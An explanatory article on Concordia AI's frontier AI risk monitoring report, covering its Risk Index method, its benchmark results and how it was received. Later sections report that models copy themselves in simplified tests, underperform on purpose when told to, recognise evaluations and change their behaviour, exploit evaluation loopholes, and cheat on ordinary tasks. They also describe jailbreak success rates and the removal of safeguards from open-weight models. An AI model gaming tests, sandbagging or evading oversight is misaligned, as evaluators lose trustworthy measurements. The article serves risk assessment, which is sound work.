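# Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report and Its Risk Index

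## What the report measures and how the Risk Index is calculated

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report is a recurring assessment of how much frontier AI models could contribute to catastrophes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, published the first edition in November 2025, along with an online platform that displays the results. This edition is for the third quarter of 2025 and covers 50 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

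Concordia AI gives each model two scores in each of four risk areas. The Capability Score measures how well the model performs tasks that could help someone do harm. The Safety Score measures how well the model's safeguards and tendencies restrain it, and a higher score means a safer model. Concordia AI then calculates a single Risk Index for each model in each area from these two scores.

### Concordia AI and its partners

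In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe Concordia AI as an independent social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Brian Tse is its chief executive, so this is the organisation's description of itself. Its stated mission is to steer AI development towards large benefits while identifying and reducing catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and to coordinate global preparation for those risks.

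Concordia AI mostly does research, gives advice and brings people together. It is not a regulator and cannot compel companies to act. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, follows Chinese policy and technical work on AI safety. According to issue #23, from autumn 2025, Concordia AI has also joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members include AI developers.

Concordia AI has co-written two guides for developers on managing the risks of frontier AI. It wrote the first, a general framework, with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and they have since revised it as version 2.0. It wrote the second, the 2026 companion by Tse and colleagues, with Z.AI, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI that grew out of Tsinghua University. The companion covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Five of its eight contributors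 work at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI. In the monitoring report, Concordia AI instead tests developers' models from outside.

### The gap the report was meant to fill

Developers publish the results of safety tests on their own models, usually in a model report, model card or system card. Concordia AI objects that these self-assessments follow no common standard and that no independent party checks them. Outside groups also test models, but often only once, and a single test cannot show how risk changes over time. Concordia AI wanted regular data that could show whether risks were rising, what drove them and where safeguards were weakest.

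*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives some outside support to the complaint about standards. It compares recent model reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests, and calls for more transparency where reporting remains limited. It covers only those tests, so it doesn't show whether reporting on cyberattacks or loss of control is any better.

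In the same month that Concordia AI's platform came out, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a one-off test that rated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI on a four-level risk scale. The test is useful for assessing those models at that date, but it doesn't show a trend or compare them with American models. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy also observed that Chinese evaluations tend to concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks. This helps explain why Concordia AI could present its platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risk.

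Official interest in monitoring was also growing, at least in legislation. On 28 October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that commits the state to improving the monitoring and evaluation of AI risks but puts no new duty on developers.

### The five steps of the method

Concordia AI first defines four risk domains. Cyber offense is the risk that a model helps someone attack computer systems. Biological risk and chemical risk are the risks that a model helps someone with dangerous organisms or substances, respectively. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily correct it. The monitoring report does not score large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation as a domain, although version 2.0 of Concordia AI's framework with Shanghai AI Lab includes red lines for them.

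For each domain, Concordia AI chooses public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks scored the same way for every model. Capability benchmarks in cyber offense, for instance, range from questions about attack techniques to exercises in exploiting software flaws. Some safety benchmarks present the model with harmful requests and record the refusal rate, the share it declines. Others add jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The report uses honesty as a stand-in for part of loss-of-control risk because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about what it is doing.

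Using public benchmarks lets outsiders repeat the tests. But developers can also see the questions, and some of them may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score overstates the model's ability.

Concordia AI then selects the models to test, taking only what it calls each company's "breakthrough models". The sample has 50 models from 15 companies, or a little over three per company, so it covers each company's main advances and omits most of its releases. This suits a report about the frontier, but the sample would be a poor guide to the average model in use.

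Concordia AI then tests all the models under the same settings, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools available and the amount of reasoning before the answer. The amount of reasoning matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. A company that tests its own model can choose settings that favor it, so its score may not be comparable with a rival's on the same benchmark. Using the same settings for every model avoids this problem, but it can understate the abilities of a model that would do better with instructions or tools made for it.

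Finally, Concordia AI summarises the capability results in a domain as the Capability Score and the safety results as the Safety Score, and combines the two into the Risk Index.

### Whether Z.AI is among the companies tested

The partnership with Z.AI would matter more if Concordia AI also rated Z.AI's models, but Concordia AI's summary of the first edition doesn't show whether it did. Besides the four companies already mentioned, the summary discusses model families from Alibaba, MiniMax, xAI and Tencent. It leaves the other seven of the 15 companies unnamed, and Z.AI could be one of them.

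If Z.AI is in the sample, Concordia AI is scoring a company whose staff it writes with, and the report should disclose that relationship next to the scores. If not, the sample lacks a prominent Chinese developer. The joint framework came out in 2026, after the first edition, so it matters more for later editions.

Co-authorship is not evidence of bias. Public benchmarks and common settings leave less room for bias than private tests would, although Concordia AI still chooses which benchmarks to use, which models count as breakthroughs and how to weigh the results. The first edition's results do not appear to favour developers from Concordia AI's own country, since the families with steadily low Risk Indices in every domain are OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

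### How two scores become one index

Concordia AI's summary does not give the formula for the Risk Index, the weights of the benchmarks or the exact test settings, and refers readers to the full report for more detail. The way Concordia AI uses the two scores makes it clear enough that more capability means more risk and more safety means less, but this is not enough to calculate the index.

Two simple rules show how much depends on the formula. Neither is Concordia AI's. The product rule multiplies the Capability Score by the distance between the Safety Score and 100, then divides by 100:

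C × (100 − S) / 100

The average rule takes the mean of the Capability Score and that same distance:

(C + 100 − S) / 2

Here are both rules for three invented models, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | Product rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | 12 | 47.5 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 20 | 45 |

B has the highest figure under both rules. Under the product rule, A's strong safeguards offset most of its ability, so it ranks as the least risky of the three. Under the average rule, its ability keeps it above C. Whether a very capable, well-guarded model ranks as riskier than a mediocre, less guarded one therefore depends as much on the choice of formula as on the test results.

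The Risk Index alone also doesn't show why a model's risk changed. Under the product rule, a model with a Capability Score and a Safety Score of 50 has an index of 25. The index rises to 30 if its successor has a Capability Score of 60 and the same Safety Score, or if the successor is equally capable but its Safety Score falls to 40. These two cases need different remedies, so readers need to see both scores alongside the index.

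Concordia AI tracks the trend over time with the cumulative maximum Risk Index, the highest index that any model has reached up to a given date. If successive models have indices of 20, 35 and 25, the cumulative maximum is 20, 35 and 35. It can never fall, so it doesn't show whether later models are safer. This makes sense for a measure of the worst model so far, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the risk of a typical model.

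Concordia AI reports changes in this maximum as percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 20 to 30 is 50%. If 50 points were added to every index, the same rise would be from 70 to 80, or about 14%, even though the models and their ranking would be unchanged. Without the formula, readers can tell from a percentage that the maximum rose, but it is hard to judge how large the rise is.

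### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Concordia AI also compares models without the index, using the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. The term "Pareto frontier" comes from economics, where it usually describes the best available trade-offs between two goods, but the models on this one have the most worrying combinations of capability and weak safeguards.

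Among the three invented models, C is off the frontier because B has a higher Capability Score (70 against 50) and a lower Safety Score (50 against 60). B is on the frontier because A, the only more capable model, is also safer. A is on the frontier whatever its Safety Score, because no model is more capable.

A model D with a Capability Score of 5 and a Safety Score of 10 would also be on the frontier, at the other end, because no other model is less safe. Yet D could hardly help anyone do anything. A place on the frontier means only that no other model in the set is both more capable and less safe, so it does not by itself mean high risk.

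If an index always rises with capability and falls with safety, the model with the highest index must still be on the frontier. For any model off the frontier, some other model is both more capable and less safe, and so has a higher index. C can therefore never come first, whatever the weights. Which frontier model comes first depends on the formula. For example, if capability gets 90% of the weight and lack of safety gets 10%, A comes first with an index of 73.5, and B has 68.

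### What kind of number the index is

The Risk Index is not a probability of harm, so an index of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of an attack or anything else. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models estimates the likelihood and severity of a harm from four dimensions: the setting in which a model runs, the people who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how resilient society is. Benchmarks mainly measure what the model can do and the safeguards built into it. They do not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how fast defenders would respond.

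The index also does not estimate damage, so a score of 40 does not mean a model will do twice the harm of one that scores 20. Scores cannot be reliably compared across domains either, because a 40 in cyber offense and a 40 in chemical risk come from different tests.

Tse and colleagues point out that malicious users can strip the safety features from an open-weight model and pass the altered copy on. A Safety Score for the developer's original release does not cover that copy. They conclude that tests before release should use more cautious warning levels for open-weight models than for models that stay under the developer's control.

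The first edition's index ranks models against one another and does not set a threshold for release. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab set thresholds in their framework, with red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. Under the framework, development or deployment of a model in the red zone should stop until the risk comes down, while a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The first edition does not tie these measures to any index value. Later editions may differ, because Concordia AI reported in August 2026, after the launch of version 2.0 of the platform, that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

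## What the capability and safety tests found

Concordia AI's summary of the first edition gives results for 12 public benchmarks, seven of capability and five of safety. The results show how frontier models performed in autumn 2025, and newer models have since far surpassed the cyber scores in particular. Any of these scores is better evidence of danger the more closely the test resembles something an attacker would need to do.

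### Cyber offense tests

WMDP-Cyber is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful for attacking computer systems. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The best model's score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. The exam leaves out material that would be dangerous in itself, and the P in its name stands for "proxy". A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but not that it can break into a computer system.

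The vulnerability-exploitation test in CyberSecEval 2, a suite from Meta, is more practical. The model is given the code of a small program with a deliberate flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. The top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7, which left little room to measure further progress. But the test programs are short and always contain a flaw, while an attacker facing real software has to search far more code that may not contain one.

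CyBench comes closest to actual hacking. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into purpose-built systems to find a hidden string of text. The model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. The top score rose from 25 to 40. If Concordia AI used all 40 tasks and gave no partial credit, that is an increase from 10 solved tasks to 16.

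That 40 is probably too low. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% on CyBench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that Concordia AI also tested. The model evidently performed better under a different setup than under Concordia AI's common settings.

### Biology and chemistry tests

BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) that would make the experiment fail. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts.

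Concordia AI also used two parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks. CloningScenarios has multi-step problems about copying and joining pieces of DNA. Two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, beat the experts on it. SeqQA has questions about DNA and protein sequences. The best model on SeqQA, GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting, scored 71.5, while the experts scored 79.

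Concordia AI concluded that models had "partially surpassed" human experts in biology. That is fair for these tasks, all of which the model completes in writing, without anyone having to carry out an experiment.

For chemistry, the summary names only WMDP-Chem, another multiple-choice exam, on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. Scores rose slightly over the year and differed little between models. The exam may be poor at separating good models from better ones, so the small rise may not mean that progress in chemistry was slow. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also suggests this. AISI used more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions and found models improving quickly against a baseline set by people with PhDs or equivalent experience.

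### Refusals, jailbreaks and honesty

The safety results were mostly poor:

| Test | What it measures | Models above the upper cut-off | Models below the lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
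| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The lower cut-off changes from test to test, so the last column does not rank the tests by difficulty. The percentages also don't quite fit a sample of 50 models, since 15% of 50 is 7.5. Concordia AI either rounded them or ran some tests on fewer models.

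In the biology tests, 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests on SciKnowEval, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio, so refusal rates depend a lot on which requests the testers chose. If 80% is the standard, both tests support Concordia AI's conclusion that most models had inadequate biological safeguards. Neither result shows how often a model turns away legitimate researchers, and a model could get full marks by refusing every question about viruses.

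StrongReject grades whether a reply would be useful to someone with a harmful aim, as well as whether the model refused, because a model that agrees to help but produces nonsense does little harm. Only the Claude and GPT families' scores stayed above 80 throughout.

Even so, a fixed set of jailbreaks is easier to resist than a person who keeps trying. According to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, although its experts needed 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier.

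Some safeguards have become much stronger since. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its prompts are private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 it listed 6.2% for biological weapons requests to Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for chemical weapons requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 47% for the Gemini requests and 13% for the GPT requests. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only rough guides.

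A model's refusals are also only part of its safeguards, because developers run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A benchmark run on the model alone would not show whether a classifier was working or missing.

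### From exercises to attacks on networks

In 2025 there was good evidence that high cyber scores overstated what models could do in practice. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench because they thought existing cyber tests were too easy or artificial. It includes networks of several computers where the model is not told which ones are vulnerable, attacks that require several exploits in sequence, and real defences.

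The researchers tested seven frontier models. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the models completed some tasks that involved a single vulnerability, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

A model that can't complete an attack may still supply part of one. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm.

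The PACEbench conclusion is now out of date. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

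Two models released after that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the institute could no longer measure their horizons well. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much text the models could process per task, so its results understate what they can do with a higher limit.

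The benchmarks in Concordia AI's first edition are also too easy to distinguish the strongest models. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench. The top CyBench score in Concordia AI's 2025 tests was 40. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to the maximum that they could hide a large gap in the ability to exploit flaws. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed that gap. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several other groups building harder tests, including the testing lab Irregular, whose benchmark includes reaching a restricted network.

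AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defences, and AISI gave the model its initial access.

Zero Energy, a harder range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user might not be able to get the same results. Although the range is a simulation, the 2025 view that models fail against realistic, defended networks no longer holds for the best models.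 The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted on its ranges, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that the progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### From written answers to laboratory work

The best check on the 2025 biology scores is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. Their tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

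These AI models were from roughly the same generation as those in Concordia AI's first edition. Some models of that generation were better than experts at finding errors in protocols, but AI help did not make novices measurably more likely to finish the work. Laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Few people in either group completed the core set, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect on that outcome.

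AISI got a more worrying result from a written task. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this result would mean that about 54% of the AI group had. The institute graded the protocols on a 10-point scale and checked a selection of them in a laboratory. AI may help beginners much more with planning an experiment than with doing one, which would explain the difference between the two studies, but their tasks and participants also differed.

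By late 2026 the models were much more capable than those in the trial, but the evidence on biology is less direct than the evidence on cyberattacks. Part of the reason, according to the newsletter *AI Radar #28*, is that measuring biological risk accurately requires expensive laboratory experiments alongside cheaper tests. A cyber range, by contrast, can be reset and run again.

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached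 the company's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models generally had similar capability and safety, except in biological risk, where open-weight models scored notably lower. However, users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so similar Safety Scores do not mean similar protection.

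Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that current methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge often fail after a little further training. Adapting a model with harmless data can also weaken its safeguards by accident. The difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and one with its safeguards removed grows with model size.

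They therefore think ordinary tests, which send a model requests and examine its replies, give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. They want developers to try removing the safeguards before release and measure what the altered model can do. By that standard, an open-weight model's refusal rate is useful for judging what happens when people run it unaltered, but close to useless for judging what a competent attacker could do with it.

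The Capability Score is a better guide to that. It may also reflect the removal of hazardous material from the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider among the most durable defences. A model that never learned the material should do worse on an exam like WMDP, whether or not it refuses anything. This defence has limits too, because a user can supply the missing information while the model is running.

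### Honesty and loss of control

MASK, the honesty test, first uses neutral questions to establish what a model treats as true. It then puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful and checks whether the answer changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is therefore considered mistaken rather than dishonest.

MASK tests honesty, which is only a proxy for part of loss-of-control risk. A model that lies in conversation could still stop whenever its operator tells it to, and one that reports all its actions truthfully could do serious damage before anyone reads the report. Loss of control also depends on whether a model has the skills to evade people and the access to use those skills, and MASK does not test either.

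Concordia AI's summary names no capability benchmark for loss of control, so readers cannot tell which abilities the Capability Score measures in that domain.

Such a benchmark might include tests like AISI's. The institute runs simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but it had seen no evidence of models attempting either behaviour spontaneously. Gray Swan measures conduct more directly, by counting how often a model cheats while doing ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Cheating on a task is still very different from escaping control, but it is more similar to it than making a false statement in a conversation is.

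### Models that recognise a test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, though the real-world implications are unclear.

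If models recognise that they are being tested, the Risk Index is likely to be too low. A model that behaves better when it recognises a safety test gets too high a Safety Score, and one that holds back on a capability test gets too low a Capability Score. This doesn't show whether, or how much, recognition affected the 2025 scores.

*AI Radar #28* argues that finding misaligned behaviour in models that recognise when they are being tested requires deep access to their internal workings. Outside testers can get that access by downloading an open-weight model, but they need the developer's cooperation for a proprietary one.

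## How the report was received and how it compares with other assessments

The first edition of the monitoring report received press coverage in China and abroad within weeks, but there is little public evidence that anyone outside Concordia AI examined its method closely.

### Press coverage and public events

*AI Safety in China #24* lists the outlets that covered the platform. Two are official: *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and *Economic Information Daily*, which belongs to the state news agency Xinhua. *IT Times*, a Chinese technology newspaper, covered it in Chinese and English. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered it twice. Alibaba, whose Qwen models Concordia AI tested, bought the *Post* in 2016.

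The list comes from Concordia AI, which has an interest in showing that people noticed its work. The list is still good evidence that the platform reached a wide audience, including readers of the official press. But reporting test results isn't the same as endorsing them, and an article in *People's Daily* doesn't mean that any ministry has committed to using the scores.

No agency appears to have responded to the Risk Index the way Chinese agencies responded to OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) that spread quickly in China in early 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw's weaknesses, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the warning more than 100,000 times. The emergency team later gave separate advice to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers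 and developers, and the main standards body drafted a guide to using the program safely. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenClaw was a product with known flaws that people could fix, while the index ranks many models at once.

Concordia AI has also presented the platform at public events. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* announced a session in Singapore on 22 January 2026, with talks on the platform, Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework and the *International AI Safety Report*, followed by a panel discussion. Support from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, shows some official interest in the subject, but Concordia AI hosted the session, so it was not an outside review of its work.

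In July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering, which President Xi Jinping attended that year for the first time. The venue was prominent, but launching there is not evidence that the government uses the scores.

### No public reply from the companies

None of the 15 companies appears to have responded publicly to its scores, and no outside researcher appears to have published a detailed critique of the index. This silence doesn't imply agreement, because companies with good scores have little reason to question them and those with bad scores may not want to draw attention to them.

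The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, surveyed nine companies about safety for its 2026 assessment. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Concordia AI's summary of its report's first edition discusses models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

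Chinese developers have taken some safety measures since the first edition. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from September and October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyber offense in the Kimi models, and a staged release of GLM-5.3, but do not link these measures to the Risk Index. Z.AI's work with Concordia AI on a risk management framework for open-weight models is a clearer example of engagement with the organisation, though the framework is not a response to the scores.

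The lack of criticism matters because specific points are open to dispute, such as whether Concordia AI's use of the same settings for every model understates some models more than others. Outsiders could check this by rerunning the public benchmarks under several settings, but nobody appears to have published the results of doing so.

### How Chinese institutions rank the same risks

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that tested 15 coding models, gave loss of control a lower priority than Concordia AI does.

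According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. It gave top priority to severe and likely risks that already exist in current systems, but gave no examples. It made data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) medium-low. CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

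Concordia AI found that the highest loss-of-control index of any model rose by 50% in a year. This doesn't contradict CAICT's rating, because the index doesn't include an estimate of likelihood and can rise while a catastrophe remains improbable. CAICT was deciding what to deal with first, whereas Concordia AI was comparing models.

They differ more on biology and chemistry. CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed their importance. Three days after CAICT published it, a government white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses as "increasingly prominent". The white paper's sections on biological and cyber issues did not mention AI.

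On cyber offense, CAICT's tests support Concordia AI's concern about weak safeguards. CAICT rated one of the 15 coding models as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, which are similar to jailbreaks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

CAICT mainly addresses companies that build and use AI. Its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), argues that industry can develop well only if safety is part of its growth, and that companies urgently need a common plan of action. This may help explain why CAICT's work has given so much weight to legal compliance and everyday failures. CAICT has also usually left out model names when publishing benchmark results. Concordia AI includes them, which is more useful to anyone choosing a model but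 more awkward for the developers.

CAICT's approach has since moved closer to Concordia AI's. In February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its testing has changed more slowly. Concordia AI notes that CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and coding security, and that it planned to test only some of the new categories in the first half of 2026. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

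The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) shows that catastrophic risk is still not the most urgent concern for many Chinese experts and their foreign partners. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference. The report considers crime and other misuse, false information, and risks to critical systems the most pressing because they already cause considerable harm. It says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood, but it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance.

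The World Internet Conference report also calls for safety evaluations that people can compare and review, which is close to what Concordia AI wants from its platform. Its contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but not Concordia AI. So companies that have not publicly responded to their scores still take part in general discussions of risk, where nobody ranks their models.

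By September 2026, China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to a Concordia AI headline. Chinese officials have therefore now expressed concern about more of the domains in the monitoring report, though the report may not have influenced them.

### Whether Chinese models match American ones in risk

Some press coverage claimed that Chinese models now match American ones in risk. The first edition's published findings don't support such a simple comparison. Concordia AI's summary describes trends for model families and gives no average or maximum for either country.

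The families differ a lot within each country, and an average for each country would hide most of these differences. Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in loss of control while GPT and Claude stayed low. Among the Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber offense, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.

The claim also depends on whether "match" refers to the average index or the highest one. Suppose three American models had indices of 10, 10 and 40, and three Chinese models each had 20. The two countries would match on average, but the highest American index would be twice the highest Chinese one, which would matter to someone worried about the single most dangerous model.

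Even a true match could be good or bad news, because Chinese models might have caught up in dangerous abilities or in safeguards.

Concordia AI's finding that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar doesn't settle how Chinese and American models compare. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, but so do some American developers.

Models with equal scores could also pose unequal risks once people start using them. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot see how people use an open-weight model, trace misuse to its source, or withdraw the model after release. But running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so they expect this misuse risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it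 worse. If they are right, similar index scores could understate how much an open-weight Chinese model and a proprietary American one differ in misuse risk, but not necessarily in loss-of-control risk.

The first edition supports at most the conclusion that high and rising risk was not confined to one country, which is useful but weaker than a finding of parity.

### Four other assessments

Other organisations have assessed some of the same models and companies in different ways. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes an index of risky behaviour by models and discusses it in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies. Shanghai AI Lab tests models against the red and yellow lines in its joint framework with Concordia AI. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models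 with American ones.

| Organisation | What it assesses | Form of the result | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Models' dangerous abilities and safeguards | An index for each model in each domain | GPT and Claude were steadily low in 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | Models' risky behaviour | An index, where lower is safer | Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices | Letter grades | No company got above C- for existential safety |
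| Shanghai AI Lab | Models in seven risk areas | Green, yellow and red zones | No model was in the red zone in 2025 |
| US government | DeepSeek's performance and security | A comparison with American models | DeepSeek was behind on both |

Both indices rate Anthropic's models favorably. The Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time, and Concordia AI had found low risk across the Claude family a little earlier. The agreement is encouraging, but the two assessments are not entirely independent. The Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP and MASK, which Concordia AI uses, so similar ideas about what to measure may partly explain the similar results.

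The Future of Life Institute assesses the same companies less favorably. Axios reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

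A company can therefore have low-risk models and still weaken its promises about future ones. Concordia AI's tests would not detect this, because they measure models that already exist. The institute's grades have the opposite weakness, because a company can publish a good policy and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

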